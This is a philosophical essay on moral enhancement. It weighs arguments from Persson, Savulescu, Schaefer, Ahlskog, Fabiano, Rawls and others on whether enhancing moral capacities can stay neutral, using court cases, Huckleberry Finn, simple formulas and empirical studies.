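As with aggression, Schaefer thinks people stop agreeing once an enhancer has to say what justice requires, or how much altruism should weigh against other things. Persson and Savulescu avoid part of this problem by leaving people to work out what justice means through moral reasoning. *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* also takes the sense of justice to be a desire to do what one thinks just. But if a man believes that justice demands revenge on a neighbouring people, strengthening his sense of justice would make him pursue revenge with more determination. To make the treatment a safeguard against catastrophe, the enhancer would have to rule out such ideas of justice, and people would disagree about which to rule out.

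Altruism raises the question of how much weight to give strangers against family. Harris worries that biomedical treatment could loosen family ties. Persson and Savulescu accept that more altruism and a stronger sense of justice would loosen them somewhat, but only where they lead to nepotism or unjust favouritism, and they don't regard this as a loss. But people disagree about which favouritism is unjust. Most people think a daughter may pay for her mother's private nurse even when the money could have vaccinated hundreds of strangers, while some utilitarians think she may not. Both sides can agree that too little altruism is bad and that too much is possible, but they disagree about the right amount. Any dose therefore favours one side, which makes Schaefer's reply strong here.

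This objection is much weaker against removing racial aversion. On every outlook that DeGrazia counts as reasonable, the right amount of racial aversion is zero, so nobody has to decide how much a fair judge should keep. The remaining objections are mostly practical, such as Harris's doubt that any drug could weaken an aversion to good people without also weakening an aversion to wicked ones. Sadism is similar. Violent aggression, Douglas's other example, is more like altruism, because even Persson and Savulescu think that some anger may be necessary to make offenders change their ways. So the argument from shared ground gives good support for removing a few feelings, but much less for strengthening virtues as the argument from catastrophe requires.

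### Controlling conduct and leaving motives alone

An enhancer could also leave people's motives as they are and prevent only the worst acts. Persson and Savulescu imagine a God Machine that would monitor everyone's mental states and could alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. If someone were about to decide on murder, torture or rape, the machine would make him change his mind or forget the idea. It would not stop petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference as bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the machine, and they don't call its interventions moral enhancement, since these don't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. Harris questions in *Moral Blindness* (2016) whether anything that prevents people from choosing to be good could be a moral enhancement, and Robert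 Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that the machine could make people unfree even without intervening.

The machine needs some moral content, though very little. People who all condemn murder still disagree about whether abortion is murder, and about bombing raids that will foreseeably kill civilians. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases. Some prohibitions would be permanent, including the ban on killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented, and the machine would stop the assembly from reclassifying these. Persson and Savulescu defend this on the grounds that democracies make mistakes, citing the rise of Hitler. But whoever writes the permanent list could also make mistakes, and the assembly would be unable to correct them.

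The God Machine would apply to everyone, whereas *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models what could happen if people chose whether to accept a constraint. In the model, people are paired at random to play one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two cooperators do better than two defectors, but each player does better individually by defecting. Each player acts through either a "moral" AI agent, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which does whatever its user prefers. Players see each other's choice of AI before either acts.

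The population contains selfish people, who care only about their material payoff, and conditional cooperators, who also value mutual cooperation but don't want to be exploited. Nobody can see which kind of person the other is. In Ao and Wu's numerical illustration, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A conditional cooperator also gets 3 in satisfaction when both cooperate. If the other player will cooperate with probability *q*, then cooperating is worth 6*q* to her and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so she cooperates only if *q* is at least one half.

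Suppose only 40 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators. Without the moral AI, everyone defects and earns 1. Ao and Wu's formulas imply that when the AI is available, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators adopt it, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate with someone who visibly cannot defect. Selfish people never adopt it and earn about 2.1 on average, while conditional cooperators earn about 1.3. Both groups are better off, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit users who have given up the option of defecting.

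Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns the higher material payoff becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*), where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *S* the exploited player's payoff and *b* the satisfaction from cooperating. That limit is one in six with the illustrative numbers, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any more. Without the technology, both types would have earned the same and the share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

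This is a mathematical result about an imagined population, without data on real users. It depends on single encounters between randomly matched people, which leave no room for reputation, and on people's preferences spreading according to material success. Ao and Wu also relax three of their assumptions:

- **Visibility.** If each player sees the other's AI only half the time, the decline stops at one in three, because the constraint attracts fewer users. For much lower visibility they haven't worked out where it stops.
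- **Enforcement.** If the constraint fails one time in ten, the decline continues slightly further, to about 15.5 per cent. Users keep most of the benefit of being trusted and occasionally get the chance to defect, so the technology stays attractive for longer.
- **The right to refuse.** If people may decline to play, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Both types earn 3 and the decline stops. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, and none favours conditional cooperators.

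Ao and Wu constrain what people do without changing what they want, so their result doesn't directly apply to a drug that makes people more altruistic. The same problem seems likely, though, if volunteers became kind to everyone and other people took advantage of them. Treating everyone would avoid the problem, but only by creating the large-scale uniformity that Schaefer opposes. The right to refuse is less drastic and may also work if enough people expect one another to use it.

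### Lowering self-interest

Ahlskog thinks strengthening altruism has another drawback, even if nobody disputes its value. He distinguishes three motives: self-interest (*s*), narrow other-regard for family and friends (*n*), and wide other-regard for strangers and society at large (*w*). Each person divides a limited resource *G* (money, time or effort) among herself, her close circle and everyone else according to the strength of these motives. If the total is fixed, strengthening one motive leaves less for the others.

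For example, suppose Nora divides her fifty pounds in proportion to the strengths of the three motives, which are 5, 3 and 2. This simple rule behaves as Ahlskog describes.

| | Nora | Family and friends | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | £25 | £15 | £10 |
| Narrow other-regard doubled | £19.20 | £23.10 | £7.70 |
| Wide other-regard doubled | £20.80 | £12.50 | £16.70 |
| Self-interest halved | £16.70 | £20 | £13.30 |
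| Spare money raised to £60 | £30 | £18 | £12 |

If Nora cares more about her family, she gives less to charity, even though she cares about strangers as much as before. Caring more about strangers likewise leaves less money for her family. Of the changes considered, only lowering her self-interest or raising her cognitive capacity leaves both groups better off. Ahlskog counts a change as a moral enhancement only if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in some situation and no less likely in any other. He therefore recommends lowering self-interest and, preferably afterwards, raising cognitive capacity, which he treats as increasing the mental energy people can spend on themselves and others.

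He suggests that people might become less self-interested if they felt less separate from the world. He cites studies of awe, mindfulness meditation and psychedelic drugs that are consistent with this, though he acknowledges that the effects of mindfulness may have other causes. The evidence about cognitive capacity is thinner. Tiredness, for example, reduces empathy as well as mental energy, so studies of sleep deprivation can't show which of the two affects people's conduct. The model also excludes people who start with no concern for others, since they would use any additional resources for themselves.

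The cognitive half of the proposal improves a capacity, if we judge it by what it alters. But Ahlskog recommends it because he expects it to make people help others more, so under Schaefer's test of aim it is direct enhancement by way of reasoning. Lowering self-interest is direct on either test, because it alters a motive in a direction the enhancer thinks better. However, it has unusually little moral content. In the table, Nora's family and the charity still share the money in the ratio of three to two, so the treatment implies no view about how much she owes to strangers compared with her family.

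A treatment that lowers self-interest involves a judgment about how much a person may keep for herself. Ahlskog concedes that lower self-interest may be good for society and bad for the person, with self-sacrifice as the extreme case. Someone worn out by caring for a relative probably needs more self-interest, and a treatment that lowered everyone's would make her worse off.

### Side effects of changing dispositions

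Ahlskog's calculation assumes that an enhancer can change one motive without changing the others. In *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Fabiano (2018) argues that moral dispositions are too complex and fragile for this assumption to be reliable. A drug that made individuals more cooperative might also make them more parochial, so a project intended to prevent nuclear war could reduce cooperation between groups. Ahlskog cites research in which oxytocin appeared to increase both cooperation within a group and spite towards outsiders, though he allows that these effects may not be real.

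Fabiano also warns that changes to motivation may be self-reinforcing and irreversible. The same drug could make people more willing to undergo further modification. They would judge the next treatment with the motives the last one gave them, and might see no reason to go back even if an outsider could see that something had gone wrong. He also worries that people who want to live in a more cooperative society may get only part of what they want if its inhabitants have changed so much that they are no longer the same people.

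He still concludes that large changes to moral dispositions are extremely desirable if enhancers can avoid these risks, because such changes could reduce most known sources of catastrophe. He doesn't oppose ordinary moral progress, but thinks that relying on it alone would require unreasonable confidence that politics can cope with dramatically new dangers. As a safeguard, he proposes a form of virtue theory to guide enhancers in balancing traits against one another and preserving people's identities. He thinks this guidance would remain sound even if we are uncertain which moral theory is right.

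Fabiano sees balance among traits as protection against the side effects of pushing one trait too far, which seems sensible. But an enhancer who follows his advice needs a view of how much loyalty, generosity or trust a good character contains. That means settling many more contested questions than an enhancer who only offers James a drug against racial aversion has to settle.

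## The case that choosing capacities already takes a moral side

Fabiano's enhancer has to decide how much loyalty or trust a good character contains. An enhancer who improves only moral capacities hopes to avoid such questions. Schaefer and Savulescu (2017), in *Better Minds, Better Morals*, a practical guide to judgement, recommend ways of thinking that tend to support good moral reasoning and decline to say which values readers should accept. Critics can object that anyone who picks ways of thinking for other people has already accepted some values on their behalf. The argument runs as follows:

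1. To name the moral capacities, an enhancer needs a view about what moral judgement and conduct involve.
2. To define a capacity, she needs a view about what counts as exercising it well.
3. To weigh two capacities that conflict, she needs a view about which should prevail.
4. To dose a capacity, she needs a view about how much of it is too much.
5. These are moral views, and some of the people she hopes to improve reject them.
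6. A programme that rests on moral views takes sides against the people who reject them.

Therefore no programme of capacities is morally neutral.

Schaefer concedes that an indirect enhancer "cannot be completely substantively neutral", because which processes lead people to better moral outcomes is a substantive question. He claims only that an indirect enhancer has to settle far fewer questions than someone who instils conclusions. It therefore matters how contested the enhancer's assumptions are and how much they decide, and both vary greatly between capacities.

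### Drawing up the list

Rowlands (2018), in *What is Moral Enhancement?*, argues that the idea of moral enhancement has no clear meaning because the idea of being moral has none. People go wrong in many ways, each of which divides into others when examined. If he is right, nobody can simply discover the complete list of moral capacities. Schaefer and Savulescu allow that abilities beyond their six capacities may also make people more reliable. But a school that adopts the six will give less attention to whatever the list omits.

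Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, note that people disagree about which traits deserve enhancement. Some would choose obedience to social rules, respect for authority and loyalty, while others would choose compassion, openness or audacity. Schaefer and Savulescu include openness but leave out obedience, respect for authority and loyalty, so people who value those traits would find a lot missing. Schaefer and Savulescu could exclude loyalty for the same reason they exclude sympathy, which is that promoting it presupposes a moral principle, in this case that people should stand by their own.

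Deference is harder to exclude. In a hypothetical village, young people take hard decisions to the elders and follow their advice. This procedure doesn't specify any conclusion in advance, and the villagers believe it leads to right answers more often than a young person's own reasoning would. An enhancer who replaces it with logic classes must think they are mistaken. Her belief is about reliability rather than right and wrong, but acting on it would change who decides moral questions in the village.

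Pavarini and colleagues doubt that an enhancer can avoid taking a moral side by improving only abilities that seem unrelated to morality, such as attention, because cognitive and moral abilities depend on each other. A longer attention span can improve moral behaviour, and people often treat cognitive skill as a virtue in itself. Pavarini and colleagues also describe critics who see the high value placed on cognitive performance as one privileged class's idea of the good life. That criticism is aimed at drugs that people take to get ahead, and it applies less to training jurors to follow evidence, since defendants of every class benefit from being judged accurately.

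### Logic, concepts and facts

The three capacities that need the fewest moral assumptions are logical competence, conceptual understanding and empirical competence. Even logic is disputed, because a few philosophers, called dialetheists, believe that some contradictions are true. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that this dispute is not moral, and that dialetheists also have reason to want people to reason well. This seems right, and it is hard to think of a moral outlook that tells its followers to reason invalidly.

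Teaching facts is almost as safe, though somebody has to choose which ones. Students who learn what happens in a slaughterhouse will probably form different views about meat than students who learn how many families depend on farming. Schaefer and Savulescu recommend a wide range of knowledge, so that people can use it in circumstances nobody foresaw. This makes the choice of facts less important, although no course can include everything.

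### What is a bias?

The objection is stronger against bias avoidance, because an enhancer who wants to reduce the influence of irrelevant factors has to know which factors are irrelevant. Schaefer and Savulescu give the example of favoring compatriots, which some people consider biased and others consider fair.

Their main reply is that such assumptions are second-order. An enhancer who declares a factor irrelevant has not told people what to conclude, and they can still reach many different judgements without it. This holds for most judgements, but not when the factor was decisive.

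Suppose Nora can give fifty pounds to a charity that would help two people in her own town or to one that would help five people abroad. She counts a neighbour's need three times as heavily as a stranger's, so the local charity scores six against five and she gives locally. A trainer who considers nearness a bias then gets her to count everyone equally. The local charity now scores two against five, so she gives abroad, even though the trainer never mentioned charity. A logic course would have left Nora free to decide whether nearness matters, but the trainer decided it for her.

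Schaefer and Savulescu's narrower definition lets each person judge what is relevant, so Nora would decide for herself whether nearness is a bias. They point out that many biases would still count, because almost nobody thinks the wording of a question should change their answer, or that they should judge themselves by easier standards than other people. They add that people accept they shouldn't favour relatives in public life, though this is less certain where a minister's family expects him to find them jobs.

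Under this narrower definition, the convinced white supremacist no longer counts as biased, and Schaefer and Savulescu concede that the definition may therefore not capture what people usually mean by bias. They hope to reach him through the other capacities, by teaching him the facts about race and getting him to think harder about what race, fairness and equality are. That could work if his racism rests on false beliefs about biology, but if he simply values white people more, he can accept all the facts and keep his view.

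Training could even make someone morally worse. Suppose a judge is sometimes moved by a Black defendant's distress and passes a lighter sentence, which he later regrets as too soft. He considers the distress irrelevant, so a course in avoiding bias would teach him to ignore it.

Even if such people are as rare today as Schaefer and Savulescu think, the narrower definition is least useful in societies where bias most needs correcting. In the slaveholding South of *Huckleberry Finn*, where people openly endorsed racial hierarchy, an enhancer using the narrower definition would have found little racial bias to correct. The wider definition would not obviously have done better, because a local enhancer would have had to decide which factors were relevant and might well have counted sympathy for runaway slaves as a bias.

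### Whose perspective?

Even if empathy only supplies information, as Schaefer and Savulescu hold, a trainer who sets exercises in empathy has to choose whose point of view students imagine. Someone thinking about torture can imagine being the prisoner, or being one of the people the prisoner's bomb would kill. A fair trainer would include both, along with everyone else who has something at stake, but in many disputes people disagree about who that is. Opponents of abortion may want students to imagine the foetus's point of view, and defenders may answer that a foetus doesn't have one. The same disagreement can arise about pigs in a course on the ethics of meat, and the trainer takes a side whether or not the exercises include the pig.

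In "Moral-Epistemic Enhancement" (2018), Norbert Paulo defends perspective-taking against the charge that it is partisan. He proposes it as a kind of moral enhancement that is neither controversial nor trivial. He classes it as a moral epistemic capacity, roughly one that helps people find out what they need to know to decide well. He argues that it almost always makes moral decisions better informed, and that training or biomedical means could improve it. He thinks academics with different ethical beliefs widely accept its importance.

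Paulo thus appeals to agreement, which is easier to find than neutrality. But agreement among academics may not extend to everyone a programme would reach. The academics also agree only about the ability in general. Two philosophers can both value perspective-taking and still disagree about whether an exercise in it should include the foetus's perspective. Paulo's argument gives good support for including perspective-taking among the capacities to improve, but less guidance on what a course should contain.

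### Openness and self-control

Openness to revision has the most obvious opponents. Schaefer and Savulescu argue that religious traditions that resist change are more open than they look, because they rely on openness to win converts and their members need it to grow in the faith. These traditions may frown on openness to abandoning the faith, but Schaefer and Savulescu say this is because they have considered the objections and judged them unsuccessful.

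This describes some believers well. Others think faith is closer to a marriage vow, and that a wife who keeps asking herself whether she could do better is already unfaithful in one way. They think even being willing to give up the faith if the arguments went against it would be a failing.

Schaefer accepts that people in certain faith traditions reject some of his standards of reasoning. He replies that enhancers need only claim that good reasoning helps people work out for themselves what is valuable, not that it is valuable in itself. He thinks that teaching this threatens individuality no more than teaching history or science. But a believer who trusts revelation over argument disputes that claim. For her, accepting it would change how she decides everything else, which learning a date in history would not do.

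Strengthening self-control to reduce weakness of will assumes that reflection deserves more trust than spontaneous feeling, and not everybody agrees. The Chinese philosopher Mencius held that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and he took this feeling to be the beginning of benevolence. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says that if the man first has to satisfy himself that morality permits him to choose her, he has had one thought too many.

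Schaefer has a fairly good answer to both. Strengthening the will changes what people do only when an impulse conflicts with their considered judgement, and neither the rescuer at the well nor the husband has such a conflict. The treatment favours reflection over feeling only when the two disagree, as they do for Huckleberry Finn. In those cases Schaefer has to rely on his argument that reflection is right more often, and someone who thinks that feeling reveals what reflection misses can dispute that argument.

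### Trade-offs and amounts

Capacities can also work against one another. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* cites the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks that correct moral judgement balances empathy with moral reasoning. He argues that strengthening empathy alone would make people readier to let strangers suffer to spare those close to them from something less serious. Schaefer and Savulescu say that the capacities they propose help one another, as when facts supply the premises for a logical argument and openness allows the conclusion to change someone's mind. That is often true, but a school still has to divide its hours between logic and empathy, and a juror who feels a victim's pain more keenly may find it harder to judge the evidence coolly.

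How much of a capacity is desirable also depends on the situation and the person's job. David Wasserman notes that we want surgeons to be detached and judges to be impartial. Sarah Chan and John Harris describe a drug that makes people more averse to inflicting harm directly, and point out that it might have stopped airline passengers from overpowering a hijacker. Guy Kahane and Savulescu reply that such cases call for more finely tuned enhancement, which might work in some contexts and switch off in others. This would solve the practical problem but make the programme less neutral, because whoever tunes the drug has to decide when people should be willing to hurt someone, a moral question that enhancing capacities was supposed to leave open.

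Even the openness that Schaefer and Savulescu favor has a limit, since they accept that people who constantly change their minds become unreliable to others. They don't say where the limit is, and a traditionalist and a radical would put it in different places.

### Rawls's two moral powers

Political philosophers have faced this problem because a liberal state has to educate children whose parents disagree about how to live. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls describes citizens as having two moral powers. The capacity for a sense of justice is the ability to understand, apply and act on fair terms of cooperation. The capacity for a conception of the good is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. These capacities play a different role from those of the competent judge in Rawls's 1951 paper. A state can help children develop them because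 it needs citizens who can treat one another fairly and take responsibility for their own lives, without claiming that a reflective life is better than an obedient one. A farmer and a professor with different religions can both understand that need.

Rawls hopes to achieve only neutrality of aim, which means the state may not design its institutions to favour a particular comprehensive doctrine (an outlook that covers most of life, such as a religion). He gives up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any just society will make some ways of life easier to pass on than others. His state would require children's education to cover their rights, including the fact that leaving their religion is not a crime, and to prepare them to support themselves and cooperate with others. He admits that this education may lead some children to adopt a liberal outlook on life as a whole, and that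 society may have to accept this with regret.

Amy Gutmann argued in "Civic Education and Social Diversity" (1995) that the skills citizens use to judge political arguments are much the same as those they would use to question their parents' way of life, so a school can hardly teach one set without the other. Her point weakens Rawls's hope that his schools would demand much less than those of Mill, who valued individuality for its own sake. It doesn't affect Rawls's justification for having the state teach these skills.

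Rawls's approach also helps settle how far to develop people's capacities, a question Schaefer leaves open. Citizens need the two powers only to the degree required to take a full part in society, so the state can stop there. Schaefer's goal of making people more reliable about moral truth has no obvious stopping point. But a state that stops when people are competent citizens gives up most of the moral improvement that advocates of enhancement hope for.

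### Two court cases

Parents have taken similar objections to court. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish and Amish Mennonite fathers refused to send their fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds beyond the eighth grade, and a court fined them five dollars each. They believed that high school would expose their children to values of competitiveness and worldly success, and draw them away from a life of faith and manual work at the age when they most needed to learn it. The state replied that education prepares people to vote and to support themselves. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court decided for the parents, finding that one or two more years of school would do little for the state's aims because Amish communities already trained their young people to be productive and law-abiding.

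Justice White agreed with the result but thought the case would have been very different if the parents had refused all schooling, because some Amish children leave the community and need to be ready for life outside it. Justice Douglas dissented in part because he wanted to know what the children thought, and only one of them had testified about her own views.

Douglas's objection also applies to the claim that an enhancer should stay neutral by doing nothing. If the state keeps out, the parents' outlook gets the advantage. The state cannot be neutral in its effects whether it acts or not, so a programme's lack of such neutrality cannot be a decisive reason to abandon it.

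The second case came closer to Schaefer and Savulescu's list. In the 1980s, schools in Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of readers that included stories from many cultures and religions. Some fundamentalist Christian parents objected, including Vicki Frost, who did not want her children exposed to other religious views without a statement that those views were wrong. She also objected to a passage that described imagination as a way of seeing what the eyes cannot. The board required every child to use the books. The parents sued and won in district court, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), holding that the schools had only exposed the children to ideas, without requiring them to affirm or deny anything.

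Judge Kennedy added in a concurrence that the state had a compelling interest in teaching children to think critically about controversial subjects and make their own judgements. The schools were training pupils in openness and in imagining other people's lives, and Frost correctly saw that this could weaken the faith she was trying to pass on. The judges could reasonably answer that the schools weren't trying to weaken it. Both sides could be right, because the parents were objecting to the effect of the teaching and the court was responding about its aim.

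### Making autonomy possible and promoting it

In "Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy" (1998) and *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000), the philosopher Harry Brighouse suggests a way to limit what schools may do by distinguishing education that facilitates autonomy from education that promotes it. Schools that facilitate autonomy teach pupils to recognise bad arguments, show them how people reason within a range of religious and secular outlooks, and leave them able to examine their own way of life. They don't try to make sure that pupils do so, just as a Latin teacher doesn't try to make sure that his pupils go through life speaking Latin.

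Brighouse thinks justice requires this much because some children aren't suited to the life their parents have planned for them. Those children may badly need the alternatives, and the others will lose little by learning about them.

The comparison with Latin doesn't quite fit. Few people who learn Latin feel constantly tempted to use it at home, while people who can spot a bad argument tend to notice when they hear one. Teaching people to spot bad arguments makes them more likely to do it, and Frost might say that this was her only worry. But Brighouse's distinction does affect what a school may require. A school may test whether an Amish girl can explain why an atheist rejects her beliefs, but it may not mark her down for being certain that the atheist is wrong.

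Brighouse's distinction divides Schaefer and Savulescu's list of capacities. Someone can have logic, conceptual understanding, empirical competence and empathetic understanding and choose not to apply them to her own faith. Openness to revision, however, is defined in their list as a motive to revise one's views, so a programme that instils it promotes autonomy. A school that wanted to avoid promoting autonomy could teach pupils how to revise a belief and let them decide whether to be open to doing so. But it would then give up openness to revision, and Schaefer and Savulescu say the other capacities achieve little without it.

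### A difference of degree

The argument at the start of this section is right that every programme for improving capacities rests on some view that somebody rejects, so the line between improving capacities and supplying conclusions can't be a line between neutral programmes and partisan ones. But some programmes are more partisan than others, and the degree matters. Very few people would object to teaching Nora to notice contradictions, and she would still decide what to do about her own. Many more would object to training her to ignore how near people are, which settles where her money goes if she gives any. Implanting the belief that she has a duty to give settles the question of duty outright.

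A sharper distinction remains between programmes that the enhancer would count as a failure if people reached certain moral judgements and programmes that the enhancer would not. Logic teaching can be the second kind, and so can training against biases that people recognise as their own. Training against whatever the enhancer considers irrelevant cannot, because if the enhancer considers nearness irrelevant, a student who still gives it weight counts as unimproved. Such training is meant to improve a capacity, but by Schaefer's own test, which looks at the enhancer's aim, it is hard to see why it should not count as direct enhancement.

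## How people's moral views and conduct change when one capacity is improved

A programme that favours no moral outlook can still change what people believe and do, sometimes for the worse. The usual example comes from chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck and his friend Jim, a runaway slave, are travelling down the Mississippi on a raft. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience troubles him, because Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed Huck, and Jim is talking about stealing his own children from a man Huck doesn't know. Huck sets off in the canoe to report Jim. But Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and when two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white.

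### Better reasoning from bad principles

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all Huck's reasons, which he draws from his principles about property and gratitude, favour handing Jim over. He has only a feeling against it. It never occurs to him that nobody can own a person, and that he is therefore not helping anyone to steal, so he thinks he was too weak to do the right thing. A logic course might have made him follow his arguments to their conclusion, and a drug that strengthened his will might have kept him paddling to the shore to turn Jim in.

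Schaefer and Savulescu admit that a better reasoner in Huck's place might have dismissed his friendship with Jim as a bias and turned him in. They first reply that they would improve all six capacities together. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about race, which better knowledge would undermine. Openness to revision might weaken Huck's sympathy, but it could also weaken his commitment to his town's morality, which already seems ambivalent. Empathetic understanding would help him see what Jim would suffer as a slave.

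Improving one capacity would help some people more than others. Huck Finn thinks he should report Jim because Jim belongs to Miss Watson. Learning that Jim is as intelligent as she is would change Huck's mind only if he thought her ownership depended on Jim being inferior, since Jim would still be her property under Missouri law. Understanding Jim's suffering would probably help Huck, because he already cares about Jim. Someone who didn't care could understand Jim's fear perfectly and still hand him over.

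Schaefer and Savulescu's second reply concerns contradictions. Suppose Huck had believed both that he should report Jim and that he should protect him. They say he would gain by giving up one belief, even if he were as likely to give up the true one as the false one, because his beliefs would no longer be certain to include a mistake. This is a real gain, but it may not improve his conduct. Before the training, Huck could act on only one of the two beliefs, and afterwards he acts on the one he has kept. If the odds are even both times, the training makes Jim no safer.

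Making people's moral beliefs more coherent would make them worse if, when two beliefs conflicted, they systematically gave up the true one. Schaefer and Savulescu say this pessimistic view is hard to justify because they see no reason why people would keep choosing wrongly. Huck Finn's upbringing looks like such a reason. Bennett says the only principles Huck has met are those of rural Missouri, where slave-owning was one kind of ownership among others and nobody questioned it. A neighbour who noticed a conflict between slavery and kindness would have found that slavery fitted better with most of what he had learned.

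Schaefer and Savulescu also argue that many moral disputes don't come from bad starting values. People who disagree about how serious a problem racism is, for example, usually agree that it is bad but disagree about how common and harmful it is. This seems true of many current disputes, and it limits the objection to issues on which a whole society's values are badly wrong, though people in that society are unlikely to know which issues these are.

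Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathies. He cites the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But he doesn't think sympathies should always override principles. A mother moved by her sick child's screams may wrongly refuse to let the doctor near him, and Bennett thinks Allied soldiers in the Second World War were right to put some of their sympathies aside. His advice resembles Schaefer and Savulescu's openness to revision, but he expects much of the pressure to revise to come from sympathy, which they leave out of their list.

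### When a stronger will helps

Bennett's second example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Bennett argues that Himmler had ordinary human sympathies and suffered from overriding them. Himmler's doctor, Felix Kersten, thought his nausea and stomach convulsions came from this conflict. Himmler told SS generals that carrying out mass murder while remaining decent had made them hard. If his will had been weaker, he might have killed fewer people.

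Neither Bennett nor Schaefer gives a formula for when self-control improves conduct, but a simple one with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Let *w* be the rate at which someone yields to impulse, *q* the chance that her considered judgement is right, and *r* the chance that her impulse is right. She then acts rightly at the rate

(1 − *w*)*q* + *wr*.

Suppose that treatment reduces *w* from 0.3 to 0.1.

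| | *q* | *r* | Right conduct before | Right conduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with mostly sound principles | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Someone with mostly bad principles and kinder impulses | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Reducing *w*, the rate at which impulse overrides judgement, by an amount *d* changes the rate of right conduct by *d*(*q* − *r*). More self-control therefore helps only when judgement is right more often than impulse (*q* > *r*). When there are just two options and impulse opposes judgement, as in Huck's case, exactly one of them is right, so *r* equals 1 − *q* and more self-control helps if judgement is right more than half the time.

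The treatment adds 6 percentage points for each person in the first row and subtracts 8 for each person in the second, so it raises the average of a mixed population as long as people in the second row make up less than about 43 per cent. This supports Schaefer's claim that reducing weakness of will need only help more often than it harms. He thinks the Huck case is striking because it is unusual, and notes that it is also fictional and somewhat contrived. He says most cases that come to mind are more like that of the person who believes she should give to charity but doesn't.

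But the average counts all wrong acts equally. Even if only 5 per cent of people are in the second row, the treatment does as much harm as good if each of their wrong acts is about fourteen times as bad as one that it prevents. Himmler is a real example, and his wrongs were far more than fourteen times as bad as a missed donation. Schaefer's argument would be stronger if he could show that the people with the worst principles don't volunteer for treatment or don't benefit much from it. He wants the treatment to be voluntary, which gives some protection, but a fanatic may be keener than most people to overcome his own hesitations.

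In the formula, self-control amplifies people's existing values by making them act on those values more consistently. Improving a capacity could instead change people's values, moving them in the same direction even if they started with different views. The two effects lead to different predictions, and psychologists have evidence of both.

### Evidence on self-control

In *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality*, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) used Swedish registers to follow more than 25,000 people with ADHD, which often makes people impulsive. Men committed 32 per cent fewer crimes while they were taking medication than while they were not, and women committed 41 per cent fewer. The researchers compared periods on and off medication for the same patient, so lasting differences between people can't explain the result. However, patients may be more likely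 to take their medication when their lives are in better order.

The result suggests that for many impulsive people in Sweden, *q* exceeds *r*, at least where the law is a fair guide to right and wrong. Where the law is a poor guide, counting crimes could mislead. A researcher who did so in Huck's Missouri would have recorded Huck's decision to protect Jim as a failure of self-control, because helping Jim escape was illegal.

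Brain stimulation allows researchers to change a capacity directly. Several experiments in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. In two experiments, researchers stimulated the right side of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in self-control, in ways they expected to make it less active. Acceptance of unfair offers rose by 21 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other, although the players still thought the offers unfair. In an experiment about criminal cases, similar stimulation made participants choose milder punishments without changing how much they blamed the offender.

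These experiments fit the idea that people can judge one way and act another, and that a capacity like self-control helps them act on their judgements. Whether that is an improvement depends on the judgement. Someone who thinks people should stand up to unfairness would see accepting the unfair offer as weakness, while someone who thinks punishment makes things worse might welcome it.

Ruff and colleagues found that even the direction of the effect varied with the situation. Stimulation intended to make the region more active raised offers by about a third when the other player could punish a low offer, but lowered them when the other player could not. The reviewers suggest that the region may help people follow the norms others expect of them, which is different from being generous. Another team reduced giving in both games with a different kind of stimulation. The reviewers also warn that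 journals tend to publish positive results, and that nobody knows exactly what a given kind of stimulation does to the brain.

### Kohlberg's attempt to measure reasoning without its conclusions

Showing that people's moral reasoning has improved requires a way to measure it separately from their conclusions, and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought he had found one. He interviewed people about dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife when he cannot afford to buy it. Kohlberg sorted their reasons into six stages by structure and said that which decision they made did not matter, so someone could reach a high stage by arguing for the theft or against it. At the fourth stage, people appeal to law and social order, and at the fifth and sixth, to principles by which they can judge the law itself.

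James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test from Kohlberg's work, replacing the interview with a questionnaire. It presents six dilemmas and asks people to rate and rank the considerations that bear on each. The main score is the percentage of weight a person gives to considerations from the higher stages, which Rest calls postconventional.

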